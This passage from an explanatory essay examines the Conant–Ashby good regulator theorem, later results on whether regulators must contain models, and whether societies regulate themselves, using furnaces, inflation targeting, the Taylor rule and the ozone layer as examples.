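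One of Thobani's reviewers suggested a charitable interpretation, that perhaps Conant and Ashby thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and where to put the range was a matter of choice. This fits a thermostat with a dial, which someone can turn down from 350°F, but it doesn't fit every case. If the furnace in the example with three kinds of day has a poor sensor that can't distinguish cold days from mild ones, then whatever setting it uses on those days, the house will be comfortable on one kind and not on the other. The lowest entropy it can reach is 0.92 bits. A furnace that stays off all year reaches this minimum, with a house that is comfortable two days in three and too cold on the third. So does a furnace that stays on high all year, with a house that is too hot two days in three. The people who live there would care which they had, but the two furnaces get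 the same score and there is no dial for moving from one result to the other.

### Citing the title

These gaps matter more because people cite the theorem for more than it proves. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) presents it as proof that a regulator must be a model of what it regulates to be effective. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects an attempt to derive machine consciousness from the theorem but accepts that regulation requires an internal model. It adds that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature in the relevant sense, which suggests that something very simple can count as a model.

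Thobani found the same habit in psychology, neuroscience and robotics. A 2020 paper advising new robotics students cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model. In 2013, Martin Seligman and three co-authors relied on it to argue that the brain needs internal models, meaning representations that let a person form expectations and simulate possible futures. But the proof doesn't require a regulator to simulate anything, and the putter at 63 degrees doesn't do so.

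*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) takes inspiration from the idea of a model as an isomorphism but finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, because its premises are "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings".

### A more generous reading

Conant and Ashby's idea may have merit even though their proof fell short of establishing it. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity*, a commentary on their 1970 paper, reconsiders it in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics, information theory and computational mechanics, which studies how physical processes store and transform information. Crutchfield sees today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of Wiener's cybernetics.

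The commentary's references include a result that gives the idea more substance. Boyd, Mandal and Crutchfield (2016), in *Leveraging Environmental Correlations*, analysed an "information ratchet", a theoretical device that moves along a tape of symbols, changes them as it goes and uses the order in them to turn heat into work. The average work it gets from each symbol obeys

⟨W⟩ ≤ k_B T ln 2 × (h′ − h),

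where T is the temperature, k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and *h* and *h*′ are the entropy rates of the tape before and after the ratchet has passed. An entropy rate is the number of bits of surprise in the next symbol for someone who has seen all the earlier ones.

To a ratchet without memory, a tape that reads 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on looks like a series of fair coin tosses, with one bit of entropy per symbol, the maximum for a binary sequence. Such a ratchet also obeys a second bound, which uses these single-symbol entropies in place of the entropy rates, so it can extract no work from this tape. A ratchet that remembers the previous symbol can predict the next one. The tape's entropy rate is zero, and the bound that uses this rate allows up to k_B T ln 2 of work per symbol, though a single ratchet with finite memory won't quite reach that limit.

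Boyd and colleagues conclude that a ratchet does best when its memory reflects the memory of the process that generated the tape. If the symbols are independent of one another, no finite ratchet does better than a memoryless one.

This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by a model, because the device has internal states that correspond to hidden states of its surroundings. The result does not repair the 1970 proof, since a ratchet that harvests work is not designed to hold an outcome steady. But it suggests a more defensible version of the slogan, in which a regulator benefits from a model to the extent that the disturbances it faces follow a pattern over time.

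### What follows for societies

Conant and Ashby's theorem assumes an optimal regulator and concludes that the responses of the simplest such regulator are a function of the system's state. The converse is false. Having a model of a system doesn't guarantee good regulation, as the 25 bad furnaces show, and an astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second without being able to affect it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that society regulates itself just because treasuries forecast tax receipts and epidemiologists simulate outbreaks.

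The theorem can't identify a regulator either, because one has to specify S, R, Z and ψ before using it. The mathematics works with parliament as R, the economy as S and the unemployment rate as Z, and it works just as well if parliament and the economy are swapped. Virgo and colleagues make a related point about goals. In their framework, an observer imposes the good set on the system, and they don't expect it to be a physical property of the system.

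If no society has a complete model of itself, the theorem implies only that no society is a *simplest optimal* regulator of itself, and nobody believed that one was. People who doubt that humanity regulates its future might hope to use the theorem to show that no society can be a good regulator of itself. Their argument has the right logical form, since it denies the theorem's conclusion in order to deny its premise, but that premise is about simplest optimal regulators rather than good regulators in general.

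A country whose response to a recession depends on which party is in office is like furnace A. It gives different responses to the same state, so its responses are not a function of S. If the two parties' policies lead to the same outcome, the country loses nothing by alternating between them. If they lead to different outcomes, the lemma implies that the country could do better. Furnace A could also do better, but it still keeps the house comfortable five days in six. A system can fall well short of the optimum and still regulate tolerably, and the theorem proves nothing about systems in that range. The third premise of the argument about humanity's future, that humanity does not regulate it, therefore needs other support.

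Conant and Ashby define p(S) as the relative frequencies of the system's states, which also makes the theorem hard to apply to the long-term future. They allow those frequencies to change slowly, in which case the best regulator has to change its model too. A government can at least try to estimate how common recessions and epidemics are, because they recur, but the future of humanity happens only once and has no relative frequency. The proof would still work if p(S) were somebody's degrees of belief, but H(Z) would then measure that person's uncertainty about the outcome, which could fall without any regulation if they became more confident.

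A government is no more likely than a thermostat to observe everything about the system it regulates. One commenter on the LessWrong post applied the theorem to the European Union's AI rules, with the EU regulator as R and the global AI ecosystem as S. The commenter concluded that the EU could never know enough about S to respond to it deterministically, and that it should write laws for bounded uncertainty. In the commenter's view, outcomes would stay uncertain unless EU institutions became able to observe more of what they regulate.

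That is mostly sensible advice, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, which has no consequences for a regulator that can't see S. A poorly informed regulator can also be deterministic, since a law can prescribe the same response to all the cases officials can't tell apart. The better reason to want more information is Touchette and Lloyd's inequality, which limits a controller's advantage over acting blind to the amount of information it has about the system.

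## Later theorems on regulators and models

Later authors proved results closer to the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Some assume a more capable regulator, such as one that regulates perfectly or can serve many goals, and others define "model" differently. These theorems apply to a society only if it meets their assumptions.

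### The internal model principle

In 1976 the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle, which engineers still rely on. Integral action, a standard way of cancelling a constant disturbance, is its simplest example.

Suppose a draught cools a room by one degree at every step. Let x(t) be the number of degrees by which the room is too cold, and let the heater make up a fraction *k* of the shortfall:

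x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − k·x(t).

The room's temperature settles when the heating equals the draught, so *k*·x = 1. With *k* = 0.5, the room stays two degrees too cold. A larger *k* reduces the error but can't remove it, because the draught never stops and this heater gives no heat when the error is zero.

Now add a memory, *m*, that accumulates a tenth of each error:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 1 − 0.5·x(t) − m(t)
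m(t+1) = m(t) + 0.1·x(t).

The memory stops changing only when x is zero, and x can stay at zero only if *m* is exactly 1. So the room reaches the right temperature, and the memory settles at the strength of the draught. A constant draught follows the rule "next value equals present value", and so does the memory once the error is zero. This shared rule is the internal model, which represents the draught rather than the room.

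In general, a controller that cancels a class of disturbances perfectly, and keeps doing so when the system changes slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates those disturbances. An integrator is enough for a constant draught, but a smooth daily swing in outdoor temperature requires an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

Wonham (2018) condenses the principle into two assertions. Error feedback and perfect regulation together imply an internal model, and perfect regulation that is "structurally stable" implies both error feedback and an internal model. Structural stability means that regulation continues despite small changes in the system. Someone could measure the draught and set a heater to add exactly one degree per step, without feedback. That works until the heater loses a tenth of its power, and then the room gets steadily colder. With integral action, the memory would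 rise to about 1.11 and the error would return to zero.

Richard Kennaway's PID temperature controllers, which seemed to work without a model, act partly on the accumulated error. This counts as a model of a constant disturbance by Francis and Wonham's standard.

However, the principle covers only perfect regulation. Ruffini notes in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) that an ordinary on/off thermostat falls outside it, because the thermostat lets the temperature cycle within a band and has no integrator. The classical theorem also covers only linear systems, and nonlinear versions need further conditions.

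Wonham later developed an abstract version that does not assume linearity. It assumes that the controller runs without outside input whenever the system is in a good state, and that the sequence of controller states determines where the whole system started. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation*, a post on LessWrong, complained that this sounds like assuming the conclusion. The post's author replied that this was about right, and that the interesting claim is that real controllers satisfy the assumptions when they work.

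Thobani criticizes the definition of a model instead. When a bicycle with front suspension rides over bumps that gradually level out, the spring's length tracks the ground's height, and the spring meets the abstract principle's conditions for containing a model. But nothing uses the spring's length to predict the ground, and the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it. Thobani proposes that a genuine model must make predictions that an agent can use. The heater's memory meets this requirement somewhat better than the spring does, because the heater acts on the stored value. If the thermometer stuck at "no error" after the room had settled, the heater would keep cancelling the draught for as long as the draught stayed the same.

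### Reading a model as a belief

Psychologists also attribute internal models to brains, usually Bayesian models, which represent beliefs and update them on evidence. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, ask how these relate to the engineers' models. They define a model as a simplified system in which each state stands for a group of the original system's states, and which changes to match as the original changes.

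Suppose the weather cycles through morning, afternoon, evening and night, and a controller alternates between two states, A and B. Let A stand for morning or evening and B for afternoon or night. Whenever the weather moves one step, so does the controller, and the correspondence holds. The controller is therefore a crude model of the weather.

Baltieri and colleagues then use the correspondence in reverse, to infer the time of day from the controller's state. Someone who knows only that the controller is in state A can infer that it is morning or evening, and one step later, when the controller is in B, that it is afternoon or night. Baltieri and colleagues prove that in every model of this kind, the controller's state can be interpreted as encoding a set of possibilities that changes as a Bayesian reasoner's beliefs would. These beliefs are "possibilistic", meaning that they treat each state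 as possible or impossible without giving it a probability.

These beliefs are very simple. A always follows B whatever the weather, so the controller never learns anything from an observation. Baltieri and colleagues therefore regard the engineers' notion of a model as a special case of a more general Bayesian one.

They also doubt two of the abstract principle's assumptions. The first is that the controller needs no outside input while the system is in a good state. A thermostat that has to keep a house between 19 and 21°C in gusty weather violates this, because it must keep responding to stay inside the band. The second is that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system, which they find hard to motivate. Without the second assumption, their proof still gives a model, but of the whole system, including the controller, instead of the environment alone.

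### Regulators with more than one goal

A thermostat can work without much of a model partly because it has only one task. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth proves a theorem about regulators whose task is not yet set, which readers call the "Gooder Regulator" theorem.

The regulator receives some data, stores part of it, and later receives more data that can change which response is best. Suppose a caretaker reads the weather instruments in the afternoon and leaves a note for the night porter, who must decide whether to heat an empty building. Heating costs *c*, and a frost without heating will burst a pipe, which costs 1. The porter should heat the building when the chance of frost is greater than *c*. If everyone knows beforehand that *c* is 0.3, the note needs only one bit, to record whether the chance is above 0.3.

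Now suppose the porter learns the price of fuel only in the evening, and *c* could be anything from 0 to 1. For any two different chances of frost, say 0.41 and 0.42, at some price the porter should heat the building in one case and not in the other, so the caretaker must write different notes for them. But if two sets of instrument readings give the same chance of frost, one note will do for both. If the caretaker stores as little as possible, the notes correspond one to one with the chances of frost.

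Wentworth's theorem generalises this. What the regulator stores must be equivalent to the posterior distribution, the probabilities of the system's states given the early data. This holds if the regulator maximises expected utility, keeps no unnecessary information, and faces a wide enough range of possible tasks that any two different posteriors require different responses in at least one task.

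Most people would call this a model, since it is stored information about the system that guides later action. But the porter would do just as well if the caretaker copied out all the raw readings without working out any probabilities, so the theorem needs the condition about unnecessary information. With a single known goal, even an optimal and economical regulator may need only one bit.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an agent is competent at many goals, but not that it is optimal. The agent's environment has finitely many states, and the agent can observe all of them and reach any one from any other. The transition probabilities, which are the chances that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, never change. For any goal made up of at most *n* steps in sequence, including either-or goals, the agent's chance of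 success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

They show how to recover the transition probabilities from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a button turns on a lamp with an unknown probability. Offer the agent a goal that it can meet in either of two ways: at most *k* of its next 100 presses work, or more than *k* do. It must commit itself with its first move. If the button works 70 per cent of the time, an optimal agent switches to "at most *k*" when *k* reaches 70. An observer who varies *k* can therefore read off the probability without opening up the agent. The error in an estimate of a probability P is at most

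√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with probability 0.5 and an optimal agent, the bound is 0.71 when *n* is 2, which is too large to be useful, and 0.07 when *n* is 101. Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it handles long enough goals. But Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover even part of the transition probabilities from the choices of agents that pursue only goals about the next state.

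Rare events are another exception. If an event has a one in a thousand chance, the error bound for an optimal agent with *n* = 101 is 0.0045, more than four times the event's probability. A very capable agent could still treat the event as impossible. This is a serious gap for anyone hoping to regulate a civilisation's future, where a single rare event could matter more than all the common ones.

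Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and can't observe everything. It also shows that the theorem requires competence at only a smaller set of goals.

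The theorem shows that the agent "contains" a world model in the sense that its choices encode the probabilities. Richens and colleagues say plainly that it doesn't show that the agent uses them to plan. The term "world model" is also loose. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings and notes that one can view even a policy, a rule for choosing actions, as implicitly containing a world model.

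### Regulation as compression

Ruffini drops goals and probabilities over states, and treats the world W and the regulator R as two computer programs that interact and print a record, such as a year of temperature readings. The complexity K of a record is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Readings that never leave 20°C need a shorter program than readings from an unheated house. Δ is the number of bits by which switching R on reduces K, and R is a good regulator when Δ is positive.

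"Model" here means shared information. M(W:R) is the number of bits saved by describing the two programs together instead of separately. Ruffini proves that, for a constant C,

P(W, R | record) ≤ C · 2^(M(W:R) − Δ),

where the probability comes from a prior that halves a program's weight for every extra bit of length. The conclusion he draws is that when a regulator makes a big difference to the record, it very probably shares a lot of information with the world. By this standard the on/off thermostat does contain a model, though a highly compressed one.

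The inequality is sound, but it doesn't support that conclusion for simple feedback regulators. Two programs can't share more information than the shorter one contains, up to a small correction. A thermostat's program might be a few hundred bits long, while Δ can reach many thousands over a long and changeable winter, so M must be far smaller than Δ. The inequality then makes the actual house and thermostat appear extremely improbable. But this probability is conditional only on the regulated record, and given 20°C all year, the prior favours a world with hardly any weather. Anyone who has also seen the record with the heating off can rule out such a world. The thermostat turned a complicated record into a simple one using information from its sensor, none of which had to be in its program.

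### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that covers every good regulator, including simple and imperfect ones. To do so, they define the model so that it depends partly on how someone chooses to describe the system.

The setup has a regulator and an environment, each with a set of possible states. At each step the regulator acts, the environment changes and produces a sensor reading, and the regulator's state changes in response, all deterministically. An observer then picks a set G of good joint states, each pairing a regulator state with an environment state. G can therefore concern the environment, as with a thermostat and the temperature of a room, or the regulator itself, as with an animal's body temperature.

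The regulator is good if there is a *regulating set* Q that contains at least one joint state, lies inside G, and is closed under the dynamics, meaning that a system that starts in Q never leaves it.

A small thermostat shows how this works. The furnace is on or off. When it is on, the room warms by one degree per step, and when it is off, the room cools by one degree. The thermostat switches on at 19°C or below, switches off at 21°C or above, and otherwise leaves the furnace as it is. Let G contain every joint state with a temperature from 19 to 21°C. Starting with the furnace on at 19°C, the system goes through this cycle:

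(on, 19) → (on, 20) → (off, 21) → (off, 20) → (on, 19).

These four joint states form a regulating set. The state (on, 21) is in G but not in Q, because the next step takes the room to 22°C.

Virgo and colleagues get the regulator's beliefs by slicing Q. For each state *x* of the regulator, let

B(x) = {y : (x, y) is in Q}.

When the furnace is on, B contains 19 and 20°C, and when it is off, B contains 20 and 21°C. An observer can treat the furnace being on as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20°C.

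To count as beliefs, these sets have to change as a sensible person's beliefs would. Someone who thinks the room is at 19 or 20°C, and knows the furnace is on, will expect 20 or 21°C next. If the sensor then reports 21°C or above, only 21°C remains possible. The thermostat switches off, and its new belief, 20 or 21°C, is less precise but still includes 21°C. Virgo and colleagues allow this loss of precision as forgetting, but they require the new belief to include every possibility that the evidence left open.

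To prove this, suppose *y* is a possible state of the environment according to B(x), so that (x, y) is in Q. After one step, the joint state becomes some (x′, y′). Since Q is closed, (x′, y′) is also in Q, so y′ is in B(x′). The new belief therefore includes whatever the old possibilities could have turned into, given the sensor reading. The argument also works in reverse, so Q is closed exactly when the beliefs update consistently.

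The other two conditions can also be stated in terms of belief. Q has at least one member exactly when the regulator's belief is consistent in at least one state. Q lies inside G exactly when, in every state, every possibility the regulator's belief allows meets its goal. So a system is a good regulator if and only if an observer can interpret it as believing, consistently and correctly, that its goal is met and will stay met.

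The proof allows the attributed beliefs to be uninteresting. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. Under the theorem, it can be interpreted as always believing that the door is somewhere in the regulating set. They call this interpretation trivial and don't recommend taking it seriously. At the other extreme is a detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects, and whose attributed beliefs would track what the detective finds out. Most systems are somewhere in between. Unlike Conant and Ashby, Virgo and colleagues therefore don't conclude that designers must begin by building a model.

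The results differ even on whether an ordinary on/off thermostat has a model.

| Result | What "model" means | Does it give an on/off thermostat a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal model principle | A copy of the process that generates the disturbances | No, because regulation isn't perfect |
| Wentworth | Stored probabilities of the system's states | No, because it has one fixed goal |
| Richens and colleagues | Transition probabilities that an observer can recover from choices | No, because it can't take on varied, long goals |
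| Ruffini | Information shared with the world's program | Yes, by Ruffini's account |
| Virgo and colleagues | Consistent beliefs that an observer can attribute | Yes |

### Regulator of what, and towards what?

Virgo and colleagues list three choices that an observer makes before calling something a regulator: where to draw its boundary, what to treat as its goal, and how to interpret it as achieving that goal. The question "Is X a regulator?" has no answer until someone has made the first two choices, and another observer may make them differently. A biologist might treat a cow as regulating its body temperature, while a farmer might treat the same cow as part of a system that regulates the length of the grass.

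This freedom makes the bare concept extremely permissive. For any deterministic system, the set Q of all joint states it will pass through from now on is nonempty and closed, so if an observer chooses Q as the good set, the system is a good regulator. On this definition, humanity perfectly regulates its future towards whatever is going to happen. The third premise of the argument about humanity's future, that humanity doesn't regulate it, is then false, but this gives no reassurance about that future.

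The definition also doesn't require a system to withstand disturbances. A pencil balanced exactly on its point stays upright if nothing touches it, so "upright" has a regulating set with one member, even though the slightest breath would knock the pencil over. Conant and Ashby required a regulator to succeed against every disturbance on a list. The version of the internal model principle that Baltieri and colleagues analyse requires the system to end up in one of its target states wherever it starts, which rules out the pencil. In the framework of Virgo and colleagues, an observer can get a similar effect by requiring the regulating set to include every state into which ordinary disturbances might push the system.

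They answer the worry that all this is arbitrary by borrowing from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that one can adopt a stance towards a system because of real patterns in its behaviour. They write that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are a "real" property of the system. In the small thermostat example, an observer chose 19 to 21°C as the good set, but whether the room stays in that range depends on the furnace and the house. If the observer had chosen 25 to 27°C, no interpretation could have produced a regulating set.

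That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but it doesn't make the concept less permissive, because the doorstop's pattern is real too. Making it less permissive requires some measure of how much success depends on what the regulator senses and does. Virgo and colleagues discuss how "intertwined" a regulator is with its environment and suggest scoring interpretations numerically, but they leave the measure for later work. They also mention a biological way to limit the choice of goals, by defining the good set as all the states in which the system still exists.

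If the good set is survival, the third premise can be tested. Humanity has survived so far, but so has every other living species, and an inert object also lasts if nothing destroys it. To show that humanity *regulates* its survival, one would need to identify disturbances that would otherwise have ended humanity, and something people sensed and did that prevented this.

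## Whether a society has the parts of a regulator

A regulator needs a goal, a way to sense the current state, a way to compare it with the goal, and a means of acting on the difference. Societies can have all four, as many countries do for inflation. A treaty that every government has joined provides them for the ozone layer. Humanity would need the same four parts on a much larger scale to regulate its future.

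### Inflation targeting

Under inflation targeting, a central bank tries to keep prices rising at a chosen rate, often 2 per cent a year. When inflation is too high, the bank raises short-term interest rates. Borrowing becomes more expensive, people and firms spend less, and sellers find it harder to raise prices. When inflation is too low, the bank lowers them. Price surveys are the sensor, a committee compares the results with the target, and the interest rate is the lever. The disturbances include oil shocks, bad harvests and banking panics.

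Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, wrote down a formula for the committee's response, which economists now call the Taylor rule:

r = p + 0.5y + 0.5(p − 2) + 2.

Here r is the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) steers, and p is inflation over the previous four quarters. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which output is above or below its trend. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The last 2 is the neutral real rate, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. With inflation on target and no output gap, the formula gives a rate of 4 per cent. If inflation rises to 4 per cent, the formula gives 4 + 0 + 1 + 2 = 7 per cent.

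So two extra points of inflation add three points to the interest rate. The third point raises the rate after inflation, which is the one that matters to borrowers, from 2 to 3 per cent. Suppose a bank added only 0.8 points for each extra point of inflation. At 4 per cent inflation it would set a rate of 5.6 per cent, and the rate after inflation would fall to 1.6 per cent. The bank would have raised its rate and still made borrowing cheaper, like a thermostat that turns the heating up when the room gets too warm. Taylor thought the Fed had made this mistake. According to *The Taylor Rule*, a later assessment of his work, he found that the Fed raised its rate less than one-for-one with inflation before 1979 and more than one-for-one afterwards. If he was right, the United States of the 1970s had a sensor and a lever, but its response was too weak to close the loop properly.

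The sensor can also be wrong. Surveys measure prices fairly directly, but officials have to estimate the economy's trend because nobody can observe it. Edward Nelson, an economist at the Bank of England, found support for the view that many commentators in the 1970s based their advice on over-optimistic estimates of how fast productive capacity was growing. If output is at its trend but officials put the trend 4 per cent too high, they will calculate an output gap of −4. At 4 per cent inflation, the formula will then give an interest rate of 5 per cent instead of 7.

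Taylor never wanted a committee to follow his formula mechanically. He wrote that operating such a rule "requires judgment and cannot be done by computer". The formula closely matches what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, except that the Fed cut rates after the stock market crash of 1987, which the formula doesn't take into account. The committee can still be a regulator without following the formula exactly, as long as its response depends on the disturbance in a suitable way. The economist Milton Friedman once suggested replacing the central bank with a computer that would expand the money supply at a steady rate whatever happened. That computer has a weaker claim to be a regulator because, like the furnace that always adds 8 degrees, it wouldn't respond to disturbances. Philip Cross, a critic of recent central banking, thinks the link between money and the economy is too variable for Friedman's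 proposal to work.

Ashby's distinction between the chooser and the regulator also has a counterpart in society. In Britain, the Chancellor chooses the inflation target and a committee at the Bank of England sets the interest rate. Choosers don't always choose very deliberately, though. The economist Thor Koeppl, in an argument summarised by McGill University, notes that Canada's 2 per cent target, which is still in place, was originally an interim goal on the way to zero inflation.

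### The record

Friedman (2003), long one of the Fed's harshest critics, conceded in *The Fed's Thermostat* that the central bank had improved. He compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat in a very variable climate, and inflation after that to the temperature of the same room with a reasonably good thermostat whose setting was slowly lowered.

He credited the improvement to central banks making stable prices their main goal. They had always had the means to control inflation, he thought, but had used them to keep interest rates low and promote employment. He didn't credit Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chairman, because central banks in New Zealand, Britain, Canada, Sweden and Australia had improved at about the same time. He didn't credit inflation targeting either, because banks with and without an explicit target did about equally well.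 If he is right, a regulator needs a goal but doesn't have to announce it.

The worst failure since then came after the pandemic. US consumer price inflation reached 9.1 per cent in June 2022, and inflation in both Britain and the euro area went above 10 per cent later that year. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022, when US inflation was already around 8 per cent. With no output gap, Taylor's formula gives a rate of 13 per cent at 8 per cent inflation. It still gives 10 per cent at 6 per cent inflation, which is a little below the reading on the Fed's preferred price index. *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate* (Clerc, 2026) reviews three books from this period, the first titled *How Monetary Policy Got Behind the Curve*. Most of the loop is covered by the errors that the economist Mohamed El-Erian, quoted by Cross, accused the Fed of making in analysis,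 forecasts, actions and communication.

US inflation then fell to 3 per cent by June 2023, although it was still above 2 per cent in late 2025. It is hard to tell how much of the fall the Fed caused. Its rate never went above 5.5 per cent, far below what the formula had prescribed. Friedman estimated that a change in the growth of money takes about two years to have much effect on prices, but most of the fall came within 15 months of the first rate rise. Policy may now work faster, partly because people expect the Fed to succeed, or much of the disturbance may have gone away by itself as supplies of energy and goods recovered.

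A two-year lag would be a serious handicap in any case. In the simple model of delay used earlier, a regulator that adjusts every quarter with an eight-quarter delay must correct less than about 18 per cent of the error each time, or the swings will never die away. Central banks reduce the problem by acting on forecasts. A rise in the oil price is visible before it affects prices in the shops, so a bank that responds to it at once is using some cause-controlled regulation, like the cow whose skin senses the cold air.

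### Friedman's thermostat

It is hard to judge a regulator by its record. Suppose someone who knows nothing about heating keeps a diary of a well-regulated house. The thermostat is set to 20°C and adjusts the furnace to the weather, but it can't adjust in advance for small disturbances such as an open window or a crowd of visitors.

| Unheated house | Furnace adds | Unforeseen change | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
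| 12°C | 8 | +1 | 21°C |
| 14°C | 6 | −1 | 19°C |
| 16°C | 4 | −1 | 19°C |
| 18°C | 2 | +1 | 21°C |

The room's temperature has exactly zero correlation with either the furnace's output or the weather. The diarist may conclude that the furnace burns fuel for no purpose and that the weather has no effect indoors. Both conclusions are badly wrong, and the correlations are zero only because the thermostat works.

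Economists call this Friedman's thermostat. Nick Rowe, a Canadian economist, used it on the podcast Macro Musings to explain how a good central bank works. The effect doesn't depend on the numbers in the table. If D is the temperature of the unheated house, R is the number of degrees the furnace adds and u is the unforeseen change, the room's temperature is Z = D + R + u. If the thermostat sets R = 20 − D, then Z = 20 + u. Z now varies only with u, and R is uncorrelated with u because the thermostat could not predict it. More generally, a regulator that makes the best use of its information leaves only errors that the information could not have predicted. Its actions are based on that information, so they can't predict the errors either.

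In a real example from Friedman's article, the Fed held money growth to 3.2 per cent a year from 1988 to 1997, then let money grow by 7.5 per cent a year, and inflation stayed low throughout. Friedman's explanation was that the Fed had offset changes in velocity, the rate at which money changes hands. Velocity rose well above its trend until 1997 and then fell back. Someone who looked only at money growth and inflation would wrongly conclude that money has little to do with prices.

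This example is less conclusive than the furnace example because nobody measures velocity separately. Economists calculate it by dividing the value of output by the quantity of money. If money growth had doubled while inflation stayed low for some unrelated reason, calculated velocity would still have fallen. Friedman's argument depends on velocity being a disturbance that the Fed countered, but his equation can't show that it was, because the equation is true by definition.

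A lack of correlation is therefore poor evidence that a regulator is useless, but it isn't evidence that the regulator works. A disconnected furnace would also show no correlation with the room's temperature. The better test is to see what happens when the regulator changes. *Historical Performance of Rule Like Monetary Policy* (2023) does this for nine countries, using the data officials had at the time. Economies were more stable when policy stayed closer to a rule, mainly because inflation was more stable. The timing of the changes suggests that policy was at least partly the cause. This is better evidence than a correlation between interest rates and inflation, but central banks don't adopt rules at random, and a government that accepts one may be prudent in other ways.

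Successful regulation can mislead the regulator too. Ashby pointed out that under error control, the steadier the outcome, the less the regulator learns from it. In Equitable Growth's *Did Inflation Targeting Destroy Its Own Signal?*, Rowe raises a related worry about central banks. A standard economic model assumes that the firms changing their prices at any moment are a perfect sample of all firms, which makes inflation a perfect signal that monetary policy has gone wrong. Rowe thinks this assumption unfairly favours inflation targeting. If the sample is biased, a bank can hit its target while the economy moves away from the goal the target was meant to serve.

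### The ozone layer

A central bank works within one country or currency union and is backed by law. Because no government has authority over the stratosphere, the ozone layer is a better test of whether humanity as a whole can act as a regulator.

Ozone high in the atmosphere blocks much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and aerosol sprays, release chlorine that destroys this ozone. Scientists first described the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Ozonloch über der Antarktis so klein wie selten* (2026). Chin and colleagues cite this as a working control loop on the scale of humanity, in which people sensed the damage, decided on a ban and carried it out.

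The parts are easy to find in the case of the ozone layer. At the South Pole, scientists measure ozone with balloon-borne sensors and an optical instrument, and report the results in Dobson units. *The hole in the ozone layer is healing* (Kovac, 2026) defines the "hole" as the area with less than 220 units. The Montreal Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel compares the readings with what governments want, usually taking the 1980 ozone level as the benchmark. *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (NOAA, 2026) describes the panel's latest report as the work of hundreds of experts. National governments act through bans and limits on production. A UN assessment cited in *Gaura din stratul de ozon de deasupra Antarcticii a ajuns mai mare* (Adevărul, 2026) found that the agreement had helped eliminate 99 per cent of ozone-depleting chemicals.

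The outcome is improving, though this is hard to see from the last two years alone. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO 2026) reports that the 2025 hole was among the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA 2026). It covered 27.1 million square kilometres on 18 September, about 90 per cent of the record set in 2000.

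The cause was an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, which kept more air cold enough for ozone to break down. A NASA-affiliated scientist quoted by NOAA estimates that the hole would have been about 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the atmosphere still held as much of the harmful chemicals as it did in 2000. Friedman's thermostat shows the need for this kind of comparison, between what happened and what would have happened without the regulator's action. The estimate relies on a model of ozone chemistry, which scientists understand much better than economists understand the velocity of money.

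The Protocol would have worked badly as a simple error-controlled regulator. If governments had relaxed their bans after the small hole of 2025 and tightened them after the large one of 2026, they would have been responding to changes in the wind. Ozone also responds slowly to a ban, because the chemicals can stay in the atmosphere for about a century. The treaty works because governments act on the cause, using a model of how the chemicals destroy ozone, and use ozone readings to check the model.

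Recovery will still take decades. The assessment that Adevărul cites expected ozone to return to 1980 levels by 2040 outside the polar regions, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) puts the hole's recovery in the 2070s. New disturbances may be part of the reason. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research that space debris and rising emissions of feedstocks, the ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use to make other products, could delay recovery by up to a decade. The Protocol largely exempts feedstocks, so it has no adequate response to this disturbance yet. Governments have amended the treaty before, and whether they do so again will show whether the loop still works.

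They also need to keep the sensor, which here is the ozone monitoring network. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. The existing bans would keep working for a while without monitoring, but nobody would find out in time if something new went wrong.

### Who "we" are

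The same parts are much harder to find for humanity's long-term future.

| | US inflation | Ozone layer | Humanity's long-term future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2 per cent a year | Ozone at 1980 levels | None agreed |
| Sensing | Price surveys | Balloons, satellites and ground stations | Measurements of many separate things |
| Comparison | The Fed's committee | The Protocol's experts and member governments | Nobody does it for the whole |
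| Action | Short-term interest rate | National bans and limits | Billions of people, and their firms and governments, acting separately |

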